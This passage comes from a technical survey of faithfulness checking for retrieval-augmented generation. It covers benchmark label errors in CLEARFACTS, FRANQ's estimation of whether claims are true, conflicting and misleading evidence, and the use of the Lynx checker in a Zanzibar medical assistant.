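| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 12.1 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 8.2 | 13.5 |

Every model scores higher on CLEARFACTS, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B gains the least and falls from second place to fifth. It goes from leading o1 by 0.7 points to trailing it by 4.2, a gap large enough to matter. The exact ranks are less certain, because a score on about 1,600 claims has a margin of error of roughly two points either way, and the models in fourth and fifth place are half a point apart.

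On GRAYFACTS, o1 scores 9.4, which is lower than the small Llama model and far below the score of about 45 that tossing a coin would get. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. That may be part of the reason, but GRAYFACTS also includes only claims where one of four language models disagreed with the label. A model that reasons like those four will disagree with most of the labels too, so it will score close to zero whether or not the labels are correct. The small Llama model probably scores higher than o1 only because it agrees with the four less often.

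Disagreement between models is better evidence that these claims are hard to settle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, neither of which helped select the cases, agree on 85.3% of CLEARFACTS but only 69.2% of GRAYFACTS.

### Whether the method favours language models

The same selection affects CLEARFACTS. Every corrected label was changed to match the output of at least one of the four models. Nobody reviewed the wrong labels that all four models agreed with, so those errors remain. The corrections therefore tend to raise the scores of models that are related to the four or make similar judgements.

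The annotators didn't work independently of the models either. Before deciding, they read a fluent argument against the original label, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but warned them not to trust it fully. The researchers also later used the prompt that had produced the disagreements to rank o1 and the other general models. That prompt lets a model accept a claim that the document only strongly implies, which is a looser standard than some of the original benchmarks used.

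At least about 70 of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported" to account for the change in totals. The number of claims labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly, even though the collection shrank by 159 claims. In AggreFact-CNN, more than half of the 47 sampled claims labelled unsupported were either relabelled "supported" or found to be ambiguous.

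As precautions, Seo and colleagues left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, required both annotators to agree before changing a label, and reviewed many disputed cases a second time. They warn against applying the 16% rate of mislabelled and ambiguous claims to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims first. The true rate could be higher, since the filter removed many vague claims. In a separate test, the filter kept only 15 of 100 sentences from RAGTruth.

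Two models from families not used in the selection gained about as much as o1. An ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gained 12.3 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 11.8. But they may still share general tendencies with the selecting models, and they were given the same prompt.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) ran a more independent check in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, an older collection of consistency tests, and had four language models label them. Two of the researchers relabelled every example on which the models' combined verdict differed from the original label. Unlike the CLEARFACTS annotators, they saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict.

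| Dataset | Task | Models disagree with the label | Label wrong | Models right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In one mislabelled example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original annotators had rejected the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016." Three of the four error rates are above the 6.7% that Seo and colleagues found, and the fourth is only slightly below it, so the label errors in Seo and colleagues' study are unlikely to come mainly from annotators deferring to a model's argument. The blind annotators agreed with the model in slightly under half of the cases where it contradicted the label, so disagreement with a model is a poor reason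 on its own to change a label. When the models' confidence was above 95%, though, more than two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong.

Nahum and colleagues also looked only at disagreements, so they too would have missed any error that the models shared with the original annotators.

### Agreement does not make a label right

RAGTruth's annotators agreed far more often than one would expect from the first-round figure for CLEARFACTS. Two people labelled each response separately, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of individual phrases, according to Greyling's article on the dataset. A third review followed when the two differed significantly. FaithBench's annotators reached an alpha of 0.75 only after discussion.

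High agreement between annotators is evidence of accurate labels only if they don't miss the same errors. Two people skimming a long response can easily both miss a small change to a name or number, and their labels still match. The relabelling by Yu and colleagues suggests that RAGTruth's annotators often missed the same errors.

Yu and colleagues' relabelling of RAGTruth mostly turned clean responses into unfaithful ones, while Seo and colleagues' relabelling for CLEARFACTS mostly turned unsupported claims into supported ones. The two teams labelled different material in different units, and among the 100 RAGTruth sentences in Seo and colleagues' sample, the number labelled supported didn't change. Still, each team's labels moved towards the standard of the model that had flagged the cases, which was strict in Yu and colleagues' project and lenient in Seo and colleagues'. The same checker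 could therefore look too lenient under Yu and colleagues' labels and too strict under Seo and colleagues'.

### Keeping more than one answer

If competent readers disagree about a claim, a benchmark could record the disagreement instead of choosing one label. FaithBench's "questionable" and "benign" labels were one attempt to do this. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that those labels are too vague to apply consistently, and they found mistakes in how FaithBench's annotators used them. They also point out that the method behind CLEARFACTS can find disputed labels, but people are still needed to distinguish ambiguous claims from annotation errors.

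The VeriGray benchmark has a label called "out-dependent" for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. For example, one article reports that Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and its summary says he won the Masters golf tournament. Anyone who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket will accept the summary. Annotators who use this label must cite a reliable web page that supplies the missing fact, so the decision depends less on what they happen to know. A second label, "ambiguous", is for sentences with several readings, and annotators record a verdict for each.

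Of the 2,044 summary sentences in VeriGray, about 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The out-dependent share alone is as large as the whole ambiguous share in Seo and colleagues' collection, although people read every sentence in VeriGray, not just the disputed ones. GPT-5 wrote some of the summaries, and about 6% of its sentences were plainly unfaithful.

Even without the doubtful sentences, the task was hard. On the clearly faithful and unfaithful ones, GPT-5 as a judge had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had 60.8%. The articles come from FaithBench, where researchers had chosen them to be difficult. Graded labels were more useful for deciding what people should check. When GPT-5 could also search the web pages that the annotators had cited, it labeled over 60% of all sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were not faithful.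 A system could pass those sentences and send the others to a person, though it would have to find its own reference pages.

Another option is to keep every annotator's vote. *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset of claims paired with Wikipedia passages, treats all the annotators' answers as valid and requires a model to predict their distribution. If six of ten annotators think a passage supports a claim, the ideal entailment score is 0.6, and a checker that returns 0.99 is overconfident. This approach suits NLI models, which already produce probabilities, but it requires several annotators per claim, because two people's votes are weak evidence of how a larger group would divide.

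*Dis2Dis* (Staliunaite and Vlachos, 2025) proposes rewriting the claim to state one reading that the evidence clearly supports. For example, "The bookmaker apologised" might become "The bookmaker said that it had meant no offence." In a retrieval system, this helps the reader by providing a better sentence instead of a warning.

But extra labels are hard for models to predict. GPT-5 recognised few of VeriGray's out-dependent sentences and usually labelled them faithful. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a similar problem with the label "conflicting evidence", on which models had F1 scores of at most about 0.2. That label may be too loosely defined.

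### How high a checker can score

Label errors limit the score that even a perfect checker can reach. Suppose a checker gave the right verdict on every claim in Seo and colleagues' original collection that has a settled answer. It would still differ from the label on the 117 mislabelled claims. On the 159 ambiguous ones, it might match all of the labels or none of them. Its accuracy would therefore lie between

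$$\frac{1749-117-159}{1749} \approx 84.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1749-117}{1749} \approx 93.3\%.$$

If it matched half of the ambiguous labels, it would score about 89%. The real limit may be lower, because some label errors probably went unnoticed, or higher, if the annotators accepted the models' arguments too readily.

The best score on CLEARFACTS in the 2025 study was 88.7, by o1 with worked examples in the prompt. In *TriQua* (August 2026), Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested two much newer open models in the same way, and they scored 86.2 and 87.6. Splitting the claims into parts lowered both scores. Liu and colleagues read 50 of the errors made with splitting and found that the main causes were their own overly strict method and CLEARFACTS labels that were still wrong or ambiguous after correction.

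The limit also varies between datasets. ExpertQA, on which no checker in the original MiniCheck comparison scored above 60%, had the largest share of ambiguous claims in Seo and colleagues' sample, at 14 in 100. After the vague claims were removed and the labels corrected, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had a macro F1 of 78.8 on ExpertQA. The remaining claims are also easier to check, so the corrected labels explain only part of the higher score. If half of the 57 "unsupported" labels in AggreFact-CNN's test set are doubtful, as in the sample, the differences between checkers on that dataset mostly reflect how closely each one matches the original annotators' standard.

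*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* estimates that label noise could explain a margin of about five points of accuracy on fact-checking benchmarks. The top five models on LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard in November 2026 were one point apart.

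## FRANQ: is a faithful answer a true one?

A corrected label still records only whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Suppose a search about the town library returns a page on its history and an old leaflet with its opening hours. An answer could then contain four kinds of claim:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The history page gives 1931 as the opening year, which is right, and the answer repeats it. | The leaflet gives 8 pm as the closing time, and the answer repeats it exactly, but the library now closes at 6. |
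| Unfaithful | The answer adds, from the model's own knowledge, that the building is Art Deco. This is right, but neither document mentions it. | The answer gives 1913 as the opening year. |

A perfect faithfulness checker would pass the outdated closing time because the retrieved context supports it, and would flag the Art Deco building, even though that claim is true. A true claim can even contradict the context. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that water has a smell, so the claim that water is odourless is unfaithful. Their "benign" label wouldn't cover this claim, since that label is for harmless additions.

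Faithful but false answers also occur outside benchmarks. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote a web page that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. An entailment model with his page as the premise would have given the claim a high score.

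### How FRANQ estimates truth

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that finding false claims matters more than finding unfaithful ones. Their method, FRANQ, uses a faithfulness score as one of three estimates:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful}) + \bigl(1-P(\text{faithful})\bigr)\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful}).$$

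The formula is a standard rule of probability, so any error comes from the estimates. AlignScore estimates the probability that the claim is faithful. For long answers, the other two estimates come from the language model that wrote the answer. For the case where the claim is faithful, FRANQ uses the probability that the model gave the claim's words with the passages in its prompt. For the case where it is unfaithful, the claim presumably came from the model's training, so FRANQ removes the passages and measures the probability that the model gives the same words.

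Bouke's training-free signal compares the same two probabilities, but it treats a high probability without the passages as a sign that a claim is unsupported. FRANQ treats it as evidence that an unsupported claim is true.

The raw probabilities are too low to use directly, because they shrink as a claim gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.11. FRANQ therefore uses a few hundred labelled claims to convert each raw score into the share of claims with similar scores that were true. It does this with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the raw score rises. The main version of FRANQ fits one function on faithful claims and another on unfaithful ones.

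With invented numbers, the library claims might come out like this:

| Claim | P(faithful) | P(true) if faithful | P(true) if unfaithful | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931. | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| The building is Art Deco. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It opened in 1913. | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| It closes at 8 pm. | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

For the Art Deco claim, the sum is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.85. A faithfulness checker would flag the claim at 0.05, while FRANQ passes it. But FRANQ also passes the outdated closing time. A passage that states a claim makes the model more confident in it, so the estimate for faithful claims is high whether or not the passage is right. In this form, FRANQ mostly corrects only one kind of error, the flagging of true claims that the passage doesn't support.

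For short answers, FRANQ can also have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. This relies on the assumption that a model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing.

### True claims that the passages don't support

To test FRANQ, Fadeeva and colleagues needed claims labelled for both faithfulness and truth. They took 44 questions from RAGTruth that had produced many hallucinations and added 32 technical ones written by GPT-4, such as how solar power generates electricity. Four small open models answered each question from three Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then labelled every claim twice, once against the passages and once against what it found online.

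People rechecked the claims that GPT-4o had labelled false or unverifiable, because only about 40% of those labels were right. In a sample, this raised the accuracy of the truth labels from 78% to 91%. The remaining errors are probably mostly claims wrongly labelled true, which nobody rechecked. So few claims are labelled false that, if 9% of the labels are wrong, the mistakes could outnumber the false claims in the dataset. The annotators also found the task difficult. On 100 claims, two annotators agreed about truth 87% of the time and about faithfulness 78% of the time, but after correcting for chance, agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55 and 0.59).

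Fadeeva and colleagues report the totals for each label separately. Even if every faithful claim is true, the remaining true claims must be unfaithful, which gives a minimum for the last column:

| Model | True | False | Faithful | True but unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 91.0% | 5.8% | 37.3% | at least 53.6% |
| Falcon 3B | 91.4% | 6.0% | 38.2% | at least 52.9% |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 5.0% | 34.6% | at least 54.0% |
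| Gemma 4B | 88.8% | 5.7% | 44.7% | at least 43.3% |

For Llama 3B, a perfect faithfulness checker would flag 626 of every 1,000 claims, and at most 58 of those would be false.

These figures exaggerate what happens in an ordinary retrieval system. The prompt required the models to take half of their claims from the passages and half from their training, so the setup deliberately produced unfaithful claims. Many of the questions were also about general technical topics, which language models can answer well from training alone.

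In older summarisation systems, unsupported content was rarely true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries against Wikipedia and Google. Of the best model's summaries, 26.9% were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true, so only about one in nine unfaithful summaries was true. Those models contained much less factual knowledge than current ones, and they were summarising particular documents, where an invented name or date is unlikely to be right.

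Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, are a more realistic case. The AI company Oumi tested them at the request of the New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports results for 1,609 overviews from early 2026:

| Overview | Share |
|---|---|
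| Right answer, every claim supported by the cited sources | 39% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Wrong answer | 9% |

Support was a weak guide to whether the answer was right. About 94% of the claims that the sources supported came from overviews with the right answer, compared with 88% of unsupported claims. Accuracy and support can also move in opposite directions. On 158 questions that Oumi tested with two versions of Google's model, right answers rose from 89% to 94%, while overviews that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

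An overview counted as right if it answered the question correctly, so it could still include an unsupported claim that was false. Oumi sells checking technology and judged support with its own unreleased model. That model was given only the passages Google linked to, so it may have flagged claims that another part of the page supports. A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches.

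### What FRANQ adds to a faithfulness score

Fadeeva and colleagues measured how well each method ranks false claims above true ones. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a checker flags more and more claims. About 6% of the claims in the long answers are false, so random ranking would score about 0.06 on them. The short answers come from four question sets, including SimpleQA, and contain many more errors. The third column gives the best of the other single scores, none of which measures whether the passages support the claim.

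| Model and task | AlignScore alone | Best other single score | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, long | 0.075 | 0.117 | 0.140 |
| Falcon 3B, long | 0.104 | 0.162 | 0.173 |
| Llama 8B, long | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 4B, long | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3B, short | 0.415 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Falcon 3B, short | 0.666 | 0.702 | 0.711 |
| Llama 8B, short | 0.432 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 12B, short | 0.376 | 0.467 | 0.496 |

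FRANQ beats AlignScore in every row, often by a wide margin. Its lead over the best other score (third column) is only 0.002 to 0.029 on short answers, and it is behind in two of the four long-answer tests. That comparison is a little unfair to FRANQ, because the best other method changes from row to row and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Still, most of the improvement on short answers evidently comes from measuring the model's uncertainty, with faithfulness adding only a little. Every method does poorly on long answers. A score of 0.14 is more than twice what random ranking would achieve, but most of the flagged claims would still be true.

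The calibration results separate faithfulness from truth more clearly. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims with scores around 0.7 have the property being measured. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the observed shares, so 0 is perfect. On long answers, AlignScore's error is 0.05 against the faithfulness labels and 0.40 against the truth labels. On short answers, its error against the truth labels is 0.13. AlignScore is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the passages support a claim, but not of the probability that the claim is true.

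FRANQ's calibration error against the truth labels is 0.03 on long answers and 0.07 on short ones. The low error on long answers is easier to achieve than it seems, because about 94% of the claims labelled true or false are true. A program that gave every claim a score of 0.94 would also be well calibrated, even though it couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

Intermediate faithfulness scores were useful. One passage about chestnuts says that most nuts ripen within 10 to 30 days, and the answer calls that period the best time to harvest. AlignScore gave the claim 0.61, a reasonable score for partial support. More than 40% of the claims scored between 0.1 and 0.9. When the researchers converted the scores to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, FRANQ's result for Llama 3B fell from 0.140 to 0.111 on long answers and from 0.631 to 0.556 on short ones.

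### False, conflicting and missing evidence

Fadeeva and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert wrong dates, people, places or events into half of the retrieved passages. They measured how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most doubtful answers, where 0 is no better than withholding at random and 1 is ideal. AlignScore fell from 0.21 to −0.03, so it was no better than chance at finding false answers. FRANQ scored 0.48, but only after the researchers replaced its usual estimate for faithful claims with the model's confidence when it wasn't given the passages. People running a working system wouldn't know when to make that change.

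The change also helps only if the model already knows the right answer. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models questions about news events, each with a passage that supports a false answer. One prompt let the model use its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. Another told it to check the passage's reliability but treat the passage as its main source. The table shows how often models gave the false answer:

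| Model | Before training cutoff, own knowledge allowed | Before cutoff, passage first | After cutoff, own knowledge allowed | After cutoff, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6% | 60.9% |

For events before the cutoff, the instruction to check the passage made the models repeat the false answer more often, because it came with an instruction to prioritize the passage. It also made them more cautious with true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on these fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and prioritized the model's own knowledge recovered at least 82.5% of the right answers that the other prompt had displaced.

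When a question is about events after their training cutoff, the models can rarely answer correctly from their training, and most of them repeated the false answer most of the time under either prompt. This is a serious limit on FRANQ too, because recent news is one of the main reasons to use retrieval. The test is harsher than most real searches, since each question comes with a single fluent passage and nothing to contradict it.

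Newer models can also follow false material even when they should be able to recognize it as false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, showed models several worked examples of a pseudoscientific rule and then asked a question about the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the answer implied by the false rule 40% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 82% of the time. These rates come from worked examples in a prompt and may not apply to retrieved documents.

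Conflicting passages cause a different problem for a checker that keeps the highest score. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald, one of the cited sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A checker could find support for either answer on that page.

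*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches return contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. The method compares each claim in an answer with each document separately and reports the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. In one example, four of an answer's six claims have evidence on both sides. FActScore would give that answer a perfect score because at least one document supports each claim.

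On 100 contentious questions, about half of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers had evidence on both sides, and asking it for a balanced answer lowered that share by only about one percentage point. Gemini 3.5 Flash could detect such conflicts with 93% accuracy, so a system could at least warn the reader. It would still need a way to choose which document to trust, such as comparing dates when two pages give different populations for the same town.

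The passages may also lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when this happened. A context counts as sufficient in that study if it contains a plausible answer, even a wrong one, so an answer based on sufficient context can also be false.

Some faithfulness scores are badly misleading when evidence is missing. The testing tool DeepEval penalizes only contradictions, so a claim that the passages never mention does not lower the score. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports DeepEval scores of about 0.90 for answers written with retrieved passages and 0.978 for answers written without any, which scored higher because they had no passages to contradict.

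### Should a checker measure faithfulness or truth?

Yu and colleagues treat the retrieved documents as authoritative. If a customer asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support, the answer should come from the company's current documents, because a model answering from memory may describe another plan or last year's terms. They count an unsupported claim as unfaithful even if it is true, so that anyone can check the verdict by reading the documents. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, makes a similar point about Google's overviews: "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

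Fadeeva and colleagues reply that false statements harm users, and that a checker that rejects true statements mislabels them as hallucinations. This matters in medicine, where a strict checker can flag sound details that are not in the supplied passages. *MAM-AI* (2026), on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts any clinical claim beyond the supplied passages as unfaithful.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) proposes asking a model each question twice and telling it to use only the passage provided. The first passage contains the answer. The second is nearly the same, but with the key fact removed or changed. A faithful model should answer the first time and say that it doesn't know the second time. Answering without the key fact is called over-answering, and declining when the fact is there is called over-abstention.

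Of 39 open models, 35 leaned towards answering questions they should have declined. When the passage lacked the key fact, Qwen3.6-27B still answered 28% of the questions, and 57% when it reasoned at length first. When the passage contained the key fact, it declined only 6% of the questions, and 2% after reasoning at length. The best model behaved correctly both with and without the key fact on 64% of the questions.

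This test measures whether the model used the passages. An entailment score can't measure that, because the checker only compares the finished answer with the passages, and the model might have given the same answer without them. This matters when a document changes, because a model that answers from memory will keep giving the old answer.

Zhang and colleagues count a correct answer as an error if the passages lack the key fact, and call this internal knowledge leakage. FRANQ is designed to accept such answers. Some of Zhang and colleagues' passages also contain false facts that the model is supposed to repeat. Qwen3.6-27B gave the expected answer 88% of the time with the original passages and 47% with the false ones. Lai and Huang would credit the model whenever it gave the true answer instead of the false one.

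Both sides have a good case, and which one applies depends on the documents. A price list or a contract largely determines the facts it states, so a customer who wants the truth needs a faithful answer from the current version. A travel blog only reports when a museum opened and can be wrong, so for such questions someone also has to assess the sources and the search. *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding* (2026) takes a middle position by choosing between the passages and the model's memory based on what the user is asking for.

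### When faithfulness is a good proxy

Suppose a checker judges faithfulness perfectly and a developer uses it to find false claims. Let $c$ be the share of true claims that the documents support, and $w$ the share of false claims that they support. Complete documents make $c$ high, and accurate ones keep $w$ low. The checker passes a share $c$ of the true claims and catches $1-w$ of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy on truth is

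$$\frac{c + (1-w)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c-w}{2}.$$

A real checker also makes mistakes about faithfulness. If its balanced accuracy on faithfulness is $B$, and its mistakes don't depend on whether a claim is true, its balanced accuracy on truth is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(c-w)(2B-1)}{2}.$$

The two sources of error multiply. The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 claims. The last two columns show the balanced accuracy of two faithfulness checkers when they are used to predict truth. The first checker judges faithfulness perfectly, and the second does so with a balanced accuracy of 80%, about the level of the best checkers on LLM-AggreFact.

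| Documents | True, supported | True, unsupported | False, supported | False, unsupported | Perfect checker | 80% checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 890 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 92% | 75% |
| Complete but outdated | 770 | 30 | 130 | 70 | 66% | 59% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 390 | 540 | 10 | 60 | 64% | 58% |

With outdated documents, even the perfect checker misses 130 of the 200 false claims. With incomplete ones, it catches most of the false claims but raises 540 false alarms to find 60 errors. The balanced accuracies are similar, but the two problems need different fixes. Outdated documents need replacing, and no checker that reads only those documents can identify which ones are outdated. Incomplete documents require a wider search or a second check of the unsupported claims against other sources.

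The shares also depend on how closely the model keeps to its passages. A model that keeps close to them makes few unsupported claims, true or false, so $c$ is high even when the documents cover little. In FRANQ's long answers, by contrast, the passages supported at most 41% of Llama 3B's true claims, largely because the prompt called for information beyond the passages.

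## Lynx in a medical assistant for Zanzibar: a checker in use

In a clinic, an answer that goes beyond its documents may contain a wrong dose. *MAM-AI* (June 2026), by Ren Yi of the Swiss university EPFL, describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs entirely on an Android device because many clinics lack reliable internet access. For each question, it retrieves three passages from a collection of 87 clinical guidelines, and Gemma 4 E4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes an answer that cites them.

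A funding delay stopped the planned field study, so no clinic has used the assistant yet. Ren Yi ran the checker, Lynx, on a computer cluster to help decide which model the app should use, but Lynx isn't part of the app. It has 70 billion parameters, far too many for a phone, and even the 4-billion-parameter model needs a device with at least 6 GB of memory.

### Lynx and HaluBench

Lynx comes from Patronus AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on 2,400 labelled examples, each with an explanation of its label written by GPT-4o. Lynx reads a question, a document and an answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with "pass" or "fail". Under its standard prompt, the answer may not contain any information that isn't in the document.

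The team also built HaluBench, a test set of about 15,000 answers on finance, medicine and general subjects. Most of its unfaithful answers were created on purpose. GPT-4o produced some by subtly altering correct answers, and others come from HaluEval. Lynx judged 87.4% of the answers in HaluBench correctly, and GPT-4o judged 86.5% correctly.

Lynx did worse on 900 answers from RAGTruth, the only part where models made the errors without being prompted to. It scored 80.2%, while the same Llama model without the fine-tuning scored 83.8%. Only 160 of these answers are unfaithful, so a checker that passed every answer would have scored 82.2%. A version trained on 2,000 additional RAGTruth examples scored 85.8%.

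### What Lynx flagged

Ren Yi gave three models the same 2,989 questions, each with up to three guideline passages already graded highly relevant, so a poor search could not affect the results. The models were Gemma 4, the similarly sized Gemma 3n, and Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and served as an upper reference. Each model answered under three prompts: a basic one; the app's prompt, which asks for concrete treatment steps before any referral; and a longer version of the app's prompt that also sets out the structure of a consultation. This produced 26,901 answers.

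Lynx flagged roughly 1,600 of them. GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers by the main cause of the failure:

| Main cause | Flagged answers | Counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 626 | Yes |
| Contradiction | 454 | Yes |
| Omission | 266 | No |
| Refusal | 243 | No |

GPT-5 judged 1,080 of these 1,589 flags (68%) to be correct. The share ranged from 47% for Gemma 4 with the basic prompt, which often left things out or declined to answer, to 93% for Qwen with the app's prompt. These counts omit what the paper describes as a small group of flags that GPT-5 found unclear. Elsewhere, the paper gives Lynx's precision as only 36% to 57% and doesn't explain the difference.

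Other checkers also mistake a refusal for an unfaithful answer. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the checker RAGAS on 20 answers to questions that the supplied material often covered only in part. RAGAS found unsupported content in all 20, including five that Mohammadi considered clean, because it counts even "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Developers could avoid some of these false alarms by removing such sentences before the check.

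### The answers Lynx passed

To estimate how many unfaithful answers Lynx had missed, Ren Yi had GPT-5 judge 50 passed answers from each of the nine combinations of model and prompt. The share that GPT-5 rejected was then applied to all the passed answers in that group, usually about 2,800. The confirmed rate counts only the flags that GPT-5 upheld, while the estimated rate adds the projected misses:

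| Model | Prompt | Confirmed rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Basic | 2.64% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 | App | 3.31% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 4 | Longer | 3.55% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3n | Basic | 6.26% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3n | App | 6.46% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 3n | Longer | 6.72% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Basic | 2.51% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | App | 3.71% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | Longer | 0.97% | 96.0% |

Qwen with the longer prompt has both the lowest confirmed rate and the highest estimated rate. Ren Yi attributes this to its answers, which were the longest. GPT-5 compared them with only three short passages, so correct medical details that weren't in those passages counted as unsupported additions. Ren Yi therefore relies on the confirmed rate.

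Length could have an effect this large, because a single statement that the passages don't support makes the whole answer unfaithful. If each statement independently has a 10% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements has a 41% chance of being unfaithful, and one with 30 has a 96% chance. Measuring the share of statements that are unsupported, instead of the share of answers that are unfaithful, would show whether Qwen's statements are unsupported more often or its answers are just longer.

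GPT-5 must have rejected about 48 of the 50 answers to give the 96.0% figure. With a sample of that size, the rejection rate for all passed answers would probably be between 87% and 99%, so the small samples can't explain the high rate.

But this doesn't show that GPT-5 was wrong, because in this study an unsupported clinical claim is unfaithful even if it is true. No clinician has checked whether the added details are sound. Ren Yi also argues that the estimate must be measuring length because it ranks Qwen, the most faithful model, last. But Qwen is the most faithful only if Lynx missed few errors. If GPT-5's verdicts are right, Lynx caught between 1% and 23% of the unfaithful answers, depending on the model and prompt, although Ren Yi says it catches almost everything.

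Lynx may miss additions in long answers. Some of its training examples come from question sets where the right answer can be a single name. GPT-5 may also be unusually strict. In a separate test on medical answers, it found that an answer met a criterion less often than the other four judges did. People would have to label a sample of the passed answers to settle the matter.

The evidence for choosing Gemma 4 is stronger than the evidence for either model's estimated rate. With the app's prompt, Gemma 4's estimated rate is about half that of Gemma 3n. On 312 clinical cases from Kenya, a different judge marked one of Gemma 4's answers as dangerous, compared with 11 of Gemma 3n's. With the longer prompt, the table shows a lower estimated rate for Gemma 3n (47.2% against 53.9%), although Ren Yi writes that Gemma 3n's is higher under every prompt. That gap is small enough to be due to chance.

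Comparisons between systems sometimes change when the judge changes. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found that two judges gave four retrieval systems different faithfulness scores but ranked them in the same order. But in Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 10 points higher than a small Llama model with one judge and 2 points lower with a stronger judge, and the 2-point difference was too small to distinguish the models.

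### Which passages to check against

Ren Yi describes two nearly identical questions about a pregnant patient. For the question with the phrase "severe nausea", the search found a treatment section that named several drugs. For the one with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, it found a general section, a definition and an exercise for students. In its second answer, the model wrote only that "an antiemetic will be given". If it had named promethazine, one of the drugs in the treatment section, a checker given only the three retrieved passages would have flagged the drug as unsupported, even though the guideline collection supports it.

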